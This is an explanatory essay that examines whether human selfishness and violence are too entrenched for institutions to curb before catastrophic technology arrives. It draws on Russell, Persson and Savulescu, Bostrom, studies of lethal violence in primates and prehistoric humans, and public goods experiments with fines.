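# Whether human self-interest and conflict are too deep for better institutions to reduce before powerful technologies arrive

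## The claim and where it comes from

Pessimism about human cooperation is an old theme in political thought, and since the early twentieth century several writers have tied it to technology. They expect people to go on cheating and fighting much as they always have, while science gives them increasingly powerful ways to do harm. Courts, treaties and police forces restrain people but take a long time to build. On this view, if an invention capable of wrecking civilization arrives before these institutions are good enough, gradual reform will come too late, and safety will depend on watching people closely and stopping them by force.

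The writers who come nearest to this view reached it by different routes. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924), started from the instincts of animals. Two moral philosophers, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), drew on evolutionary psychology. Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), needed hardly any theory of human nature at all. None of them sets out the whole argument as a single chain. In full it has three premises and a conclusion:

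1. People are disposed to defect and to fight, and these dispositions will persist. To defect is to take a private gain by breaking or refusing an arrangement that would leave everyone better off if all kept it.
2. Institutions reduce the effects of these dispositions only slowly. An institution is a lasting set of rules together with the means of applying them.
3. Technology that could cause a catastrophe on a world scale will arrive before institutions are good enough to control it.
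4. Therefore safety must rest on vigilance, meaning an endless watch for dangerous acts, and on coercive security, meaning surveillance, threats, policing and armed force.

The third premise compares how fast institutions can improve with how fast technology arrives. A treaty that takes thirty years to negotiate and enforce comes in time if the dangerous technology is forty years away but too late if it is twenty years away, even though human nature is the same in both cases. So even strong evidence that people are selfish and institutions are slow is not enough to settle whether reform will come in time. One also has to know how long it will be before a technology arrives that could cause or prevent a global catastrophe.

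The conclusion also requires the premise that people can build the means of coercion faster than they can build courts, treaties or trust. Police forces, surveillance agencies and world governments are institutions too, so if all institutions improve too slowly, these will also arrive too late, leaving the pessimist with no policy to recommend.

The idea that selfishness and conflict run "too deep" for reform is also ambiguous. It may mean that dispositions (what a person or group tends to want or do) cannot change, or that behaviour cannot change. A driver who loves speed will often slow down for a camera without loving speed any less, so showing that a disposition is permanent does not show that the behaviour is permanent too.

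### Why people defect

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of defection. It goes back to early 1950, when the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play a game with this structure a hundred times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists.

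The *Prisoner's Dilemma* page on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, gives a version with simple numbers. Two prisoners who cannot communicate each face one year in prison. Each can betray the other, which takes a year off the betrayer's own sentence and adds two years to the other's.

| | Second prisoner stays silent | Second prisoner betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **First prisoner stays silent** | 1 year each | First serves 3, second goes free |
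| **First prisoner betrays** | First goes free, second serves 3 | 2 years each |

If the second prisoner stays silent, the first serves one year if he also stays silent and none if he betrays. If the second betrays, the first serves three years if he stays silent and two if he betrays. Betrayal saves the first prisoner a year either way, so he does not need to guess what the second will do. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defecting (betraying) strictly dominates cooperating (staying silent). The four results are called the temptation (going free), the reward (one year), the punishment (two years) and the sucker's payoff (three years). The second prisoner reasons in the same way, so both betray and serve two years each, although they would have served only one year each if both had stayed silent.

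Neither prisoner has to be cruel or stupid for this to happen. The result follows from the payoffs, so changing the payoffs can change the result. Suppose a gang punishes informers, and each prisoner dreads the punishment as much as two extra years in prison. If the other prisoner stays silent, betrayal is now as bad as two years in prison, while silence brings one. If the other prisoner betrays, betrayal is as bad as four years, while silence brings three. Both prisoners will therefore keep quiet, though they are as selfish as before. The pessimist's argument then depends on whether anyone can impose such penalties on the people and governments that matter, and do so in time.

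### Old instincts and new powers

Russell wrote *Icarus* as an answer to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, whose *Daedalus* had described how science might make people happy. Russell feared that science would instead serve the power of dominant groups. He argued that an animal species in a stable environment reaches a balance between its passions and the conditions of its life, and that a sudden change in those conditions upsets the balance. Wolves need a fierce hunger because food is hard to get, but their descendants, domestic dogs, overeat whenever their owners let them. He thought industry had upset the balance in human beings too, by giving their instincts for power and rivalry far more scope: "Over-eating is not a serious danger, but over-fighting is."

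Russell's account of how this leads to war is more economic than biological. Machines free labour from producing necessities, and nations put much of that labour into armies, munitions and propaganda. Railways and the telegraph allow a central authority to command large populations, but the resulting organization is almost entirely national. Russell thought business leaders cared more about beating their rivals than about making money, since they could have become richer by combining across borders long ago. Similarly, two football teams could score many more goals by taking turns to kick the ball into each net, but each wants to beat the other.

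This diagnosis differs from the prisoner's dilemma and calls for a different remedy. Each prisoner wants a short sentence and does not care what happens to the other, so an arrangement exists that suits both. No arrangement can suit two teams that each want to beat the other, so there is nothing for a penalty to enforce. Russell regarded plain selfishness as a comparatively mild vice. He held that what benefits one man in the long run mostly benefits others as well, and that people miss this because hatred distorts their view of their own interests. His example, which he admitted he had read somewhere he could no longer recall, was the early Quaker shopkeepers who refused on principle to haggle and grew rich because customers liked fixed prices. He feared collective passions, above all hatred and rivalry towards other groups.

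He concluded from this that a world government was necessary and that only force would establish it. He argued that inventions keep raising the most efficient size for an organization, until running the whole world as one economic unit becomes technically possible. Two rival blocs would then fight for control, and the winner would impose a single order. At first the victors would rule as tyrants because they feared new upheavals. Once they had put down the first half-dozen revolts, the defeated would lose hope. The rulers, feeling secure and having no rival, would become lazier and less harsh, and something more democratic could grow.

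The last stage is the weakest. Russell offered no historical case of a world-conquering power that mellowed in this way. He was the earliest of these writers to recommend coercion on a world scale, and he called domination by one group, perhaps the United States, the "only solid hope." But the one empire he used as a comparison was Rome, and he closed the essay by wondering whether the collapse of civilization might be preferable to something so sterile.

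He also considered changing people's motives. He imagined a secret society of physiologists kidnapping the world's rulers and injecting them with a substance that would make them benevolent. But he argued that the physiologists would have to be benevolent already to attempt this, because otherwise they would make their fortunes by giving army recruits injections to make them ferocious.

Russell makes a real case for the first premise, at least as it concerns rivalry between groups, and for the conclusion, but he says much less about speed. He asserts that the League of Nations, the international body founded after the First World War, could not succeed until nations had agreed on how to divide up raw materials and markets, but he does not estimate how long that would take. He also does not say when or how science will become able to destroy civilization, beyond a passing remark that bacteriology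 might one day let people exterminate their enemies. A century later, there is no world government and civilization has not collapsed. This cannot refute Russell, because he gave no date, but it does suggest that civilization can last quite a long time without a world government.

### A morality for small groups

Nearly ninety years after *Icarus*, Persson and Savulescu revived the idea of a mismatch between human nature and human power, and described it in more detail. Savulescu and Persson (2012) point out in *Unfit for the future*, an article drawn from their book, that for most of the roughly 150,000 years humans have existed, they lived in groups of no more than about 150, with tools that affected a few acres. Human morality evolved to suit that life. People feel worse about causing a harm than about failing to provide a benefit. They care most about the near future and a small circle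 of family and friends, and they mistrust strangers. When many people jointly cause a bad outcome, each feels little responsibility for it.

These habits worked reasonably well in a village, but climate change shows what happens when billions of people have them. Savulescu and Persson compare it to herdsmen who share a pasture. A herdsman who cuts back his grazing gains nothing if the others' animals eat the grass he spares, so he will cut back only if he trusts enough of the others to do the same. Trust falls as the group grows, and free riders, who benefit from a shared effort without contributing, become harder to spot. Nobody can even detect the effect of one person's carbon dioxide emissions, so shame and guilt do little to limit them.

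They argue that democracy does not help, because the same people do the voting. Their argument uses the jury theorem, which is usually cited in defence of democracy. According to the theorem, if each voter has even a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority of a very large electorate is almost certain to be right. But if a shared bias towards the near and familiar makes each voter slightly more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is almost certain to choose badly.

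In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue that the stakes are rising because technology magnifies our power both to harm people and to benefit them, and the power to harm is greater to begin with. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but very few ever get the chance to save that many. A human life depends on countless conditions, and removing any one of them is enough to end it.

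The bioethicist John Harris found this absurd. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* he called their outlook pessimistic "to the point of paranoia", and he objected that a permanent measure such as a vaccine may save more people than the disease ever killed. Persson and Savulescu replied that eradicating smallpox took a worldwide programme ten years, whereas someone who released a modified virus in every major airport could kill as many people far more quickly. This compares a real programme with a hypothetical attack, though it is hard to deny that spreading a disease takes less knowledge than developing a vaccine. Another of their examples is harder to reconcile with pessimism, because in it institutions restrain people who could do great harm without first improving their character. Hundreds of lives depend on pilots, doctors and chefs, they note, and laws and security measures discourage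 these people from abusing their position.

Persson and Savulescu compare the two speeds explicitly. They contrast the small moral improvement since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates with the enormous progress of technology over the same period, though they measure neither. They concede that wars and outbreaks of violence are less common in the modern world than they once were, but they answer that a single outbreak could now be enough to end all life on Earth. This shifts the burden from the second premise to the third, because even if institutions have done a good deal, the standard they must meet has risen faster.

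Persson and Savulescu's most useful exchange on the meaning of "too deep" is with the philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan. In *Moral Hard-Wiring and Moral Enhancement* (2017), Persson and Savulescu call a moral trait hard-wired if it has a genetic basis and appears in normal social conditions. They count among such traits the preference for kin, the urge to repay both favours and injuries, and the bias towards the near future. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, deny that evolution has hard-wired tribal morality into people. They also argue that, even if it has, institutions can get people who are incapable of loving foreigners to act as if foreigners mattered as much as compatriots. Persson and Savulescu agree, but answer that in a democracy somebody must first persuade voters to elect politicians who propose such institutions, and that voters with narrow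 sympathies will refuse.

The reply is a good one when voters would have to make sacrifices for other people's benefit, as with global poverty or the climate of the next century, which are the cases Persson and Savulescu have in mind. It is much weaker when the catastrophe would kill the voters themselves. Even entirely selfish voters have reason to support controls on a weapon that threatens their own cities, if they believe the threat is real and expect other countries to accept the same controls.

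Persson and Savulescu accept only part of the pessimist's position. They want research into moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, genetic change or other biomedical means to make people's motives more moral, and they say outright that human beings are not biologically doomed to destroy themselves. They therefore support the first premise only for as long as nobody intervenes in human biology. They also admit that the research may not succeed in time, so their remedy faces the same time limit as the others. They partly accept the pessimist's view of coercion. The writer Kaj Sotala, in *Book review* (2012), reports that their book calls for people to be ready to give up their privacy so that the authorities can stop terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. He complains that they dismiss any moral right to privacy in four pages, without considering the harmless people whom exposure would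 ruin. In *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, a reply to another critic, Persson and Savulescu still deny that there is a moral right to privacy but allow that the common good may justify legal rights to it.

An ancient disposition is not necessarily fixed, though Russell's dogs and Persson and Savulescu's villagers can both suggest that it is. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* (2021) points out that this debate ultimately depends on whether and how people can change a disposition, which is a separate question from its origin.

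### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom avoids that problem by assuming very little about where human motives come from. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people can't put a ball back. His main example is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. He attributes this to luck, because nobody knew beforehand that nuclear bombs would be so hard to make.

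The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts longer than a decade. As a share of the people alive, that death toll would be more than twice the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. Bostrom set the threshold well below extinction because he thinks a disaster of this size would already outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

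The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

1. **Limited capacity for preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
2. **Limited capacity for global governance.** The world has no dependable way of solving global coordination problems or protecting what all countries share, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
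3. **Diverse motivations.** Large numbers of people and states act on a wide and recognizably human range of motives. Many of them pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom names the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

The word "semi-anarchic" covers individuals as well as governments. Even well-run states fail to prevent every murder. The world can survive these failures now, but it might not if each murderer could destroy a city.

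The third feature is weaker than the pessimist's first premise. Bostrom describes people's current motives and does not say that they are permanent, although he doubts that anyone could change them widely enough to remove the danger. He gives more support to the second premise, at least for agreements between states. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Governments need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, negotiate its terms and set up the means to carry it out, and by the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind. He says little about the institutions that restrain people inside a country, where a single government can legislate.

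The third premise has the least support. Under the hypothesis, the danger arrives "at some point", which could be next year or several centuries away. Bostrom does argue that there could be little warning once a danger becomes visible, perhaps only days if a blogger works out how anybody could turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon. Protection may take longer to build than the warning allows, so he concludes that some of it would have to exist beforehand.

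He is also the only one of these writers to address whether coercive institutions can develop faster than others. He observes that better surveillance technology is increasing states' power to monitor their own citizens much faster than anything is moving the world towards effective global governance. Even so, he expects a reliable system of preventive policing to take many years to build. He allows that one dominant superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough global governance for the purposes of his hypothesis, which brings his position close to Russell's.

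Bostrom regards whether the world is vulnerable as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. He takes no position on whether stronger surveillance and global governance would be desirable on balance, and he sets aside most objections to them as already familiar. He argues that the hypothesis gives people a reason to want both, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not estimate that probability.

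## How deeply self-interest and violence are rooted in people

A trait that is hard-wired in Persson and Savulescu's sense is inherited and close to universal. The pessimist's first premise also requires that people act on the trait at a more or less fixed rate, which does not follow from its being inherited and common. Almost everyone is born liking sugar, but the amount people eat has varied enormously between countries and centuries. Violence and selfishness may vary in the same way.

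### Killing among mammals

Biologists can estimate what a species inherited by comparing it with its relatives. In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016) collected records of more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species. For each species, they calculated the percentage of deaths caused by its own members, including through infanticide, cannibalism and fights between groups. For humans, they counted war, homicide, infanticide and execution. The average for mammals was 0.3 per cent.

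The biologists then predicted the human figure without using any data on modern humans. Because related species tend to resemble one another, they could estimate it from the mammal family tree, giving most weight to our closest relatives, much as someone might guess a stranger's height from the heights of siblings and cousins. They predicted that killings by other humans would account for 2 per cent of human deaths, nearly seven times the mammal average. Their estimates for the ancestors of all primates and of all apes were similar, at 2.3 and 1.8 per cent, so a raised level of killing seems to be much older than humanity. Species that live in groups or defend territories also kill more of their own members than other species, and humans do both.

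Gómez and colleagues compared this prediction with records from about 600 human populations, from the Palaeolithic to the present.

| Type of society | Description | Share of deaths from violence, compared with the predicted 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Prehistoric bands and tribes | Small and mostly egalitarian; bands are nomadic, tribes usually live in villages | About the same |
| Present-day bands and tribes | As above | Higher |
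| Chiefdoms | Ranked societies, usually organized by kinship | Higher |
| States | Large, politically organized societies | Lower |

Some of the differences are large. In a comment published in Horgan's *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*, the anthropologist Brian Ferguson read the biologists' chart as showing 8 or 9 per cent for chiefdoms. Pagel (2016), in *Lethal violence deep in the human lineage*, a commentary in the same issue of *Nature*, put the highest rates at 15 to 30 per cent, in samples from 3,000 to 500 years ago, though with a lot of uncertainty.

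The prediction of 2 per cent is less exact than the margin of 0.02 percentage points given by Gómez and colleagues suggests. That margin reflects how closely their many runs of the model agreed, and a single species can differ from its relatives by much more. Chimpanzees and bonobos are each other's closest relatives, yet chimpanzees kill one another far more often. Ferguson pointed out that nobody had recorded a bonobo killing another bonobo.

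It is also unclear what humans inherited. Related species share genes, but they often share ways of life too, and either could make their rates of killing similar. Ferguson argued that an ability to kill is very different from an innate tendency to kill, and that the 2 per cent figure is compatible with either. In an earlier commentary, Pagel had anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that animals that live in an environment for long enough usually adapt to it genetically, and that a wolf raised among sheep will probably turn on them one day. This makes an inherited tendency plausible, especially since the raised level of killing goes back so far in the primate line, but it does not measure how strong the tendency is in people.

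Ferguson also cited *Ardipithecus ramidus*, a species from about 4.4 million years ago that may be a direct ancestor of humans. Its teeth show almost none of the features linked to fighting between males, and its males were only slightly larger than its females. If it was an ancestor, violence may have fallen and risen again between the early apes and modern humans. A method that relies mainly on living species would not detect that change.

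### Mild aggression and killing

Gómez and colleagues combined every kind of killing into one number. In *The Origin of Human Lethal Violence* (2016), the anthropologist Agustín Fuentes objected that aggression is not a single trait, and that aggression, violence and lethal violence are different. If he is right, asking how aggressive humans are "by nature" makes little sense without specifying the kind of aggression.

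Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, tested this on 100 kinds of group-living primates, including humans. They distinguished five types of aggression:

- mild aggression between groups, such as threats, chases and minor bites
- mild aggression within a group
- killing adults of another group
- killing adults of one's own group
- killing infants

Researchers found reports of infanticide in 65 per cent of the primates they studied, of adults killing adults from other groups in 22 per cent, and of adults killing adults from their own group in 19 per cent. They then estimated how strongly each type of killing was correlated with the others across the primate family tree, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between the two kinds of adult killing was 0.52, and their correlations with infanticide were 0.44 and 0.48. These estimates are imprecise,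 and the range for the strongest runs from 0.01 to 0.87. The correlations between mild aggression and killing were weaker still, between −0.32 and 0.26. These data were compatible with no relationship, so primates that often show mild aggression were not noticeably more likely to kill.

The links between types of killing were clear among males but mostly weak among females. Ancestry also explained more of the variation in killing than in mild aggression. It accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in infanticide, for instance, but only 9 per cent for mild aggression within groups. If any part of primate violence is deeply inherited, it seems to be the capacity for killing rather than mild aggression.

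The main weakness is in the data on killing. Majolo and colleagues wanted to compare rates but could find out only whether observers had ever recorded a killing of each type. A species in which one adult killed another once in fifty years therefore counts the same as one in which this happens every year, and the results don't directly show how often humans kill. Killings are also rare and hard to observe in the wild, so a little-studied species may look more peaceful than it is. The team found evidence of adult killing in seven species that an earlier dataset listed as free of it. A comparison between species also can't show whether a particular quarrel between two people is likely to end in murder.

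A population can apparently stay quarrelsome and competitive without being especially lethal, which weakens the idea that "cheating and fighting" come from one disposition that societies must either suppress or endure. Majolo and colleagues note that killing an adult is dangerous for the attacker, so it usually happens when attackers outnumber the victim, and it is easier for animals that can plan and work together. This fits Russell's view that the greatest danger comes from collective passions, since people who cooperate well within their group are also better equipped to attack another one.

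### Violence before states

If modern states or farming had created violence, people who lived before both should show few signs of it. Archaeologists look for these signs on skeletons, mainly skull fractures, forearms broken while warding off blows, and weapon points lodged in bone.

One of the longest records of violence comes from the coast of the Atacama Desert in northern Chile, where people lived by fishing, hunting and gathering for some 10,000 years. Standen, Santoro and colleagues (2023), in *Violence in fishing, hunting, and gathering societies of the Atacama Desert coast*, examined the remains of 288 adults who died before contact with Europeans. The desert preserved skin and other soft tissue on about a fifth of the bodies, so the researchers could also see wounds that had never reached the bone. In an earlier study of the period from 10,000 to 4,000 years ago, about 25 per cent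 of the people examined had injuries consistent with violence, and the share stayed steady throughout. The 2023 study extended the record to 1450 and again found that violence became neither more nor less common. But violence became considerably more lethal after about 1000 BC, around the time farmers settled in the neighbouring valleys and trade in prestige goods grew. Chemical traces in the remains indicate that few of the people came from outside the coast, so the violence was probably mostly between locals.

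In *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe*, Fibiger, Ahlström and colleagues (2023) compiled data on skull injuries in 2,363 early European farmers.

| Region | People examined | With any skull injury | With a lethal skull injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 456 | 12.2% | 5.0% |
| Denmark | 261 | 16.9% | 4.6% |
| France | 687 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| Germany | 634 | 7.6% | 3.5% |
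| Northern Spain | 208 | 12.0% | 0.5% |
| Sweden | 117 | 9.4% | 2.6% |

Some of these farmers died in massacres. *A massacre of early Neolithic farmers in the high Pyrenees* (Alt, Tejedor Rodríguez and colleagues, 2020) describes the remains of five adults and four children from Els Trocs, a cave in the Spanish Pyrenees. Attackers killed them in about 5300 BCE. The adults had arrow wounds to the head, and both adults and children had injuries from blows all over their bodies. Nobody knows whether the killers were local foragers defending their hunting grounds or other farmers who wanted the pasture.

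The 25 per cent in Chile is a share of people with injuries, many of whom recovered, while the 2 per cent that Gómez and colleagues predicted is a share of deaths, so the two do not conflict. Much violence leaves no mark on bone. Fibiger and colleagues cite a study of nineteenth-century arrow injuries in which only about a third of the wounds hit a bone. Gómez and colleagues looked for a resulting undercount and found none, but they could check only periods with both skeletons and official death statistics, which excludes prehistory.

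Farming seems to have made violence more common in Europe. Fibiger and colleagues estimate that roughly 2.3 per cent of earlier European hunter-gatherers had skull injuries, compared with an average of about 11 per cent of farmers. They warn that the two figures are not directly comparable, because many of the hunter-gatherers' skulls are fragmentary or missing. Still, they conclude that the increase was probably real and attribute it to competition over land, larger groups and growing inequality.

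Scholars disagree more about whether foragers waged war than about whether they killed one another. Ferguson believes that homicide is very old but that war, in which one group collectively attacks another, came late. He noted that scholars who think war has always existed often claim that violence caused 15 to 25 per cent of prehistoric deaths, whereas Gómez and colleagues found about 2 per cent in their oldest samples, counting every kind of killing. He blames expanding colonial societies for much of the violence that observers later recorded among bands and tribes. According to *Managing the stresses of group-living in the transition to village life*, the anthropologists Fry and Söderberg reviewed violent deaths in 21 small-scale societies and found that, on average, 56 per cent happened within communities and 38 per cent between them.

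*Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* (Basava, 2025) reviews the dispute over whether mobile foragers wage war and concludes that they do, though its frequency and severity vary. At Jebel Sahaba, a burial site between 13,000 and 18,000 years old, men, women and children had injuries from repeated attacks. Foragers may also have been massacred at Nataruk about 10,000 years ago. Small raiding parties do not build fortifications and may fight with their hunting weapons, so they leave little for archaeologists to find. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows whether such sites are typical, and because most of the foragers anthropologists have studied had already come into contact with states.

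The pessimist's case does not depend on war being an ancient instinct. Violence of some kind occurred in societies without police, kings or farms, on different continents and over thousands of years, which is good evidence that the capacity for it is universal among human societies. If organized war began only with settled life, that would count against such an instinct. But almost everyone now lives in settled societies, so a late origin would not make war easier to abolish.

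### What makes violence rise and fall

This evidence counts against the idea that people commit violence at a fixed rate. Even the fishers of the Atacama, whose overall level of violence hardly changed, began to kill more of their victims. In Gómez and colleagues' data, the share of deaths from violence rose well above 2 per cent in some periods and later fell below it. Pagel believes humans are innately more violent than the average mammal, but accepts that these changes were probably too fast for genes to explain.

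Fuentes went further and argued that the biologists' own data undermine their emphasis on inheritance. The level of killing stayed at about 2 per cent for most of the human past and rose when societies became more complex and unequal, which he read as evidence that social conditions amplified a low ancestral level of violence. His reading fits the rise well but doesn't explain the original 2 per cent, which is high for a mammal.

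One possible cause of such changes is scarcity, especially when some people have much more than others. McCool and Codding (2023), in *US homicide rates increase when resources are scarce and unequally distributed*, treat violence as a risky way to gain money or status, which makes more sense to someone who has little to lose and can see others who have a lot. Poverty pushes many people towards destitution, while inequality can leave some desperate even where the average income is high. They therefore expected killings to be most common where both were severe.

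McCool and Codding compared homicide, poverty and income inequality in all 50 American states, using data for 1990, 2000 and each year from 2005 to 2020. Poverty and inequality were each associated with more homicide, and the rate was highest where both were high. Their model accounted for about 47 per cent of the variation, but predicted too few killings in several violent states, including Louisiana and Maryland in some years. A correlation between state averages cannot establish their claim that deprivation is a "sufficient" condition for homicide to increase. Poor and unequal states may differ from others in many ways that affect homicide, such as gun ownership, and the study did not control for these. The theory behind the correlation is plausible, and they found a similar pattern in an earlier comparison of farming and other societies that store resources.

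Violence on the Atacama coast is hard to explain with a simple theory of scarcity. Standen and colleagues concluded that it was independent of demographic and ecological changes for 6,000 years. They still suggest that competition for the same resources in such a harsh place, together with the lack of any central authority, may have sustained it. This is possible, since persistent causes could keep violence at a steady level, but the record offers no way to test this explanation.

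States appear to reduce killing, which Gómez and colleagues attribute to the state's monopoly on the legitimate use of force. Ferguson attributed part of the difference to the share of people who fight. In societies without states, nearly every man of fighting age goes to war, whereas a state sends a specialized army that is a much smaller share of its population. The share of the population that dies can therefore fall without anyone becoming more reluctant to fight.

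People in complex societies don't seem to treat their enemies more gently than people in simpler ones. Basava studied the conduct of war in 73 societies, mostly from anthropologists' descriptions, and scored each from 1 to 8 by how many categories of enemy its warriors tended to kill. The eight categories were male and female infants, children, younger adults and older adults. Social complexity, which Basava measured by population, centralization and levels of government, made almost no difference to the score. Its estimated effect was −0.13 points, with a range from −0.83 to 0.58. Societies that expanded by conquest scored about one point higher, but the range for that estimate also included zero.

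The variation between societies was much greater than any effect of complexity. In 33 of the 73, warriors at least sometimes killed enemies of every age and both sexes, while in 13 they at least sometimes limited their killing to fighting men. Among the Mae Enga of Papua New Guinea, custom protected women, children, refugees and the wounded. Kapauku warriors, also in New Guinea, were forbidden to injure women and girls but could kill very small boys. Small societies without courts or governments can evidently impose some limits on killing.

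Basava's sample was not random and left out the wars of nation-states from the First World War onwards. The scale also records whom people killed, not how many. Even so, the results support the pessimist in one respect. A strong state may keep the peace among its own citizens, but that is little reason to expect it to show restraint towards foreigners, and rival states may well hold the most dangerous technologies.

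Gómez concluded from his team's work that people can change the level of violence by changing their social environment. "We can build a more pacific society if we wish," he said in Popular Science's *How Humans Evolved To Hurt Each Other*. The magazine added that the drive to harm is "not genetic," but his team did not find that. Their results do support the claim that social conditions matter a great deal. His claim that we can build a more peaceful society "if we wish" is harder to justify, because the level of killing also rose for long periods, and the data don't show whether anyone brought about the later fall on purpose or how quickly people could repeat it.

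### How selfish people are

Economists measure selfishness with games played for real money. The most common is the public goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to larger groups. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. A student could keep the tokens or put some into a shared project, and every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. Each token contributed therefore earned the group 1.6 tokens but left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off. Each student would end up with 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything, and with 20 if nobody contributed. A student who cared only about money would do best by contributing nothing, whatever the others did.

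The researchers asked each student how much he or she would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. About 30 per cent were free riders, who would give nothing whatever the others gave. Half were conditional cooperators, who would give more if the others gave more. Another 14 per cent would give more as the others' average rose to about half of their tokens, and less as it rose further. The rest followed no clear pattern. Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk pooled later repetitions of the experiment, with about 7,000 participants, in *Conditional cooperation* (2018). Roughly three in five were conditional cooperators and one in five were free riders.

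These results contradict the claim that everyone is selfish, but they do not mean that cooperation will last if people are left to themselves. Many conditional cooperators give slightly less than they expect from others. Suppose the members of a group start by giving 10 tokens each, then in every later round give nine-tenths of the previous average. After five such rounds, they will be giving fewer than 6 tokens each, even though none of them is a free rider. Adding a few free riders speeds up the decline. So cooperation can collapse among people who would mostly prefer to cooperate, and an observer who saw only the collapse might conclude that they were selfish. But the same people may keep contributing if they have good reason to expect that others will, for example because the group can punish anyone who does not.

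The games are limited evidence because the players are often students, the sums are small and the groups are temporary. The results cannot show whether people inherit or learn a tendency to free ride. It would be a mistake to apply the percentages to governments, which answer to voters, armies and allies.

*Did cooperation among strangers decline in the United States?* (Mingliang Yuan, Giuliana Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) combined 511 American studies of games like these, conducted from 1956 to 2017 with more than 63,000 participants, and found that cooperation had risen slightly. This counts against the fear that modern life is making people more selfish towards strangers, but such a small, slow change would do little to protect people from a danger that might arrive within a few decades.

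## How rules change behaviour when motives stay the same

Rules can change behaviour much faster than motives change, because they alter what a person gains by defecting without changing what the person wants. The example of the gang that frightened two selfish prisoners into silence is imaginary, but economists have measured the same effect in experiments with real money, and a parking crackdown in New York provided a test among officials from 149 countries.

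### What a fine does to a free rider

In the public goods game described above, four players with 20 tokens each finish with 32 if all contribute everything and with 20 if nobody does. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the project holds 60 tokens. Each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so each player receives 24. The free rider also has the 20 tokens he kept, so he finishes with 44.

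A new rule then lets players fine one another after seeing who contributed what. Each token spent on a fine takes three tokens from the person fined. If each of the three contributors spends 3 tokens on fining the free rider, the free rider loses 27 and finishes with 17.

| What the fourth player does | Each of the other three | The fourth player |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes everything | 32 | 32 |
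| Contributes nothing, and nobody fines him | 24 | 44 |
| Contributes nothing, and each of the others fines him 9 | 21 | 17 |

The fourth player gains 12 tokens by free riding if there are no fines, but loses 15 if the others fine him. Even a completely selfish player will therefore contribute if he expects to be fined. The others could spend less and still deter him, since any total fine above 12 tokens makes free riding unprofitable, and five tokens between them would buy a fine of 15.

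But each contributor must pay 3 tokens to fine the free rider, and would rather leave it to the other two, whose fines would still bring him down to 26. If all three reason like this, nobody fines him. Economists call this a second-order free-rider problem, because the players are now free riding on the punishment. Playing for a fixed number of rounds does not solve it. Selfish players will not pay for fines in the last round, when there is no later behaviour to influence, so nobody has a reason to contribute in that round. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the start. If everyone were selfish and knew that everyone else was too, the power to fine would make no difference.

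### Adding fines to the game

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested that prediction on 112 students. Each student played ten rounds with fines and ten without, in an order that varied between groups. Some students kept the same three partners throughout. A computer regrouped the others every round, so they could expect almost no later benefit from paying to fine someone. The fines differed a little from those in the example. Each penalty point removed 10 per cent of a player's earnings for the round, and the price rose from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten.

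| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without fines, all rounds | With fines, all rounds | Without fines, last round | With fines, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same partners throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New groups every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Both sets of figures come from the same people, whose contributions rose or fell sharply as soon as the rule changed. In one group, all four members contributed nothing in the last round without fines and everything in the last round with them. Their characters are very unlikely to have improved that much in a two-hour session.

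The prediction failed because many students were willing to pay to fine others even when they could expect nothing in return. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger. They asked 33 other students to imagine contributing 16 tokens to a project, alongside two people who gave 14 and 18, and then meeting a fourth member who had given 2. The students rated their annoyance with that member from 1 to 7, and the median was 6. The rule gave people who resented free riders a way to punish them, and the selfish players adjusted. In this experiment, the urge to repay injuries, which Persson and Savulescu count among our hard-wired traits, kept cooperation going.

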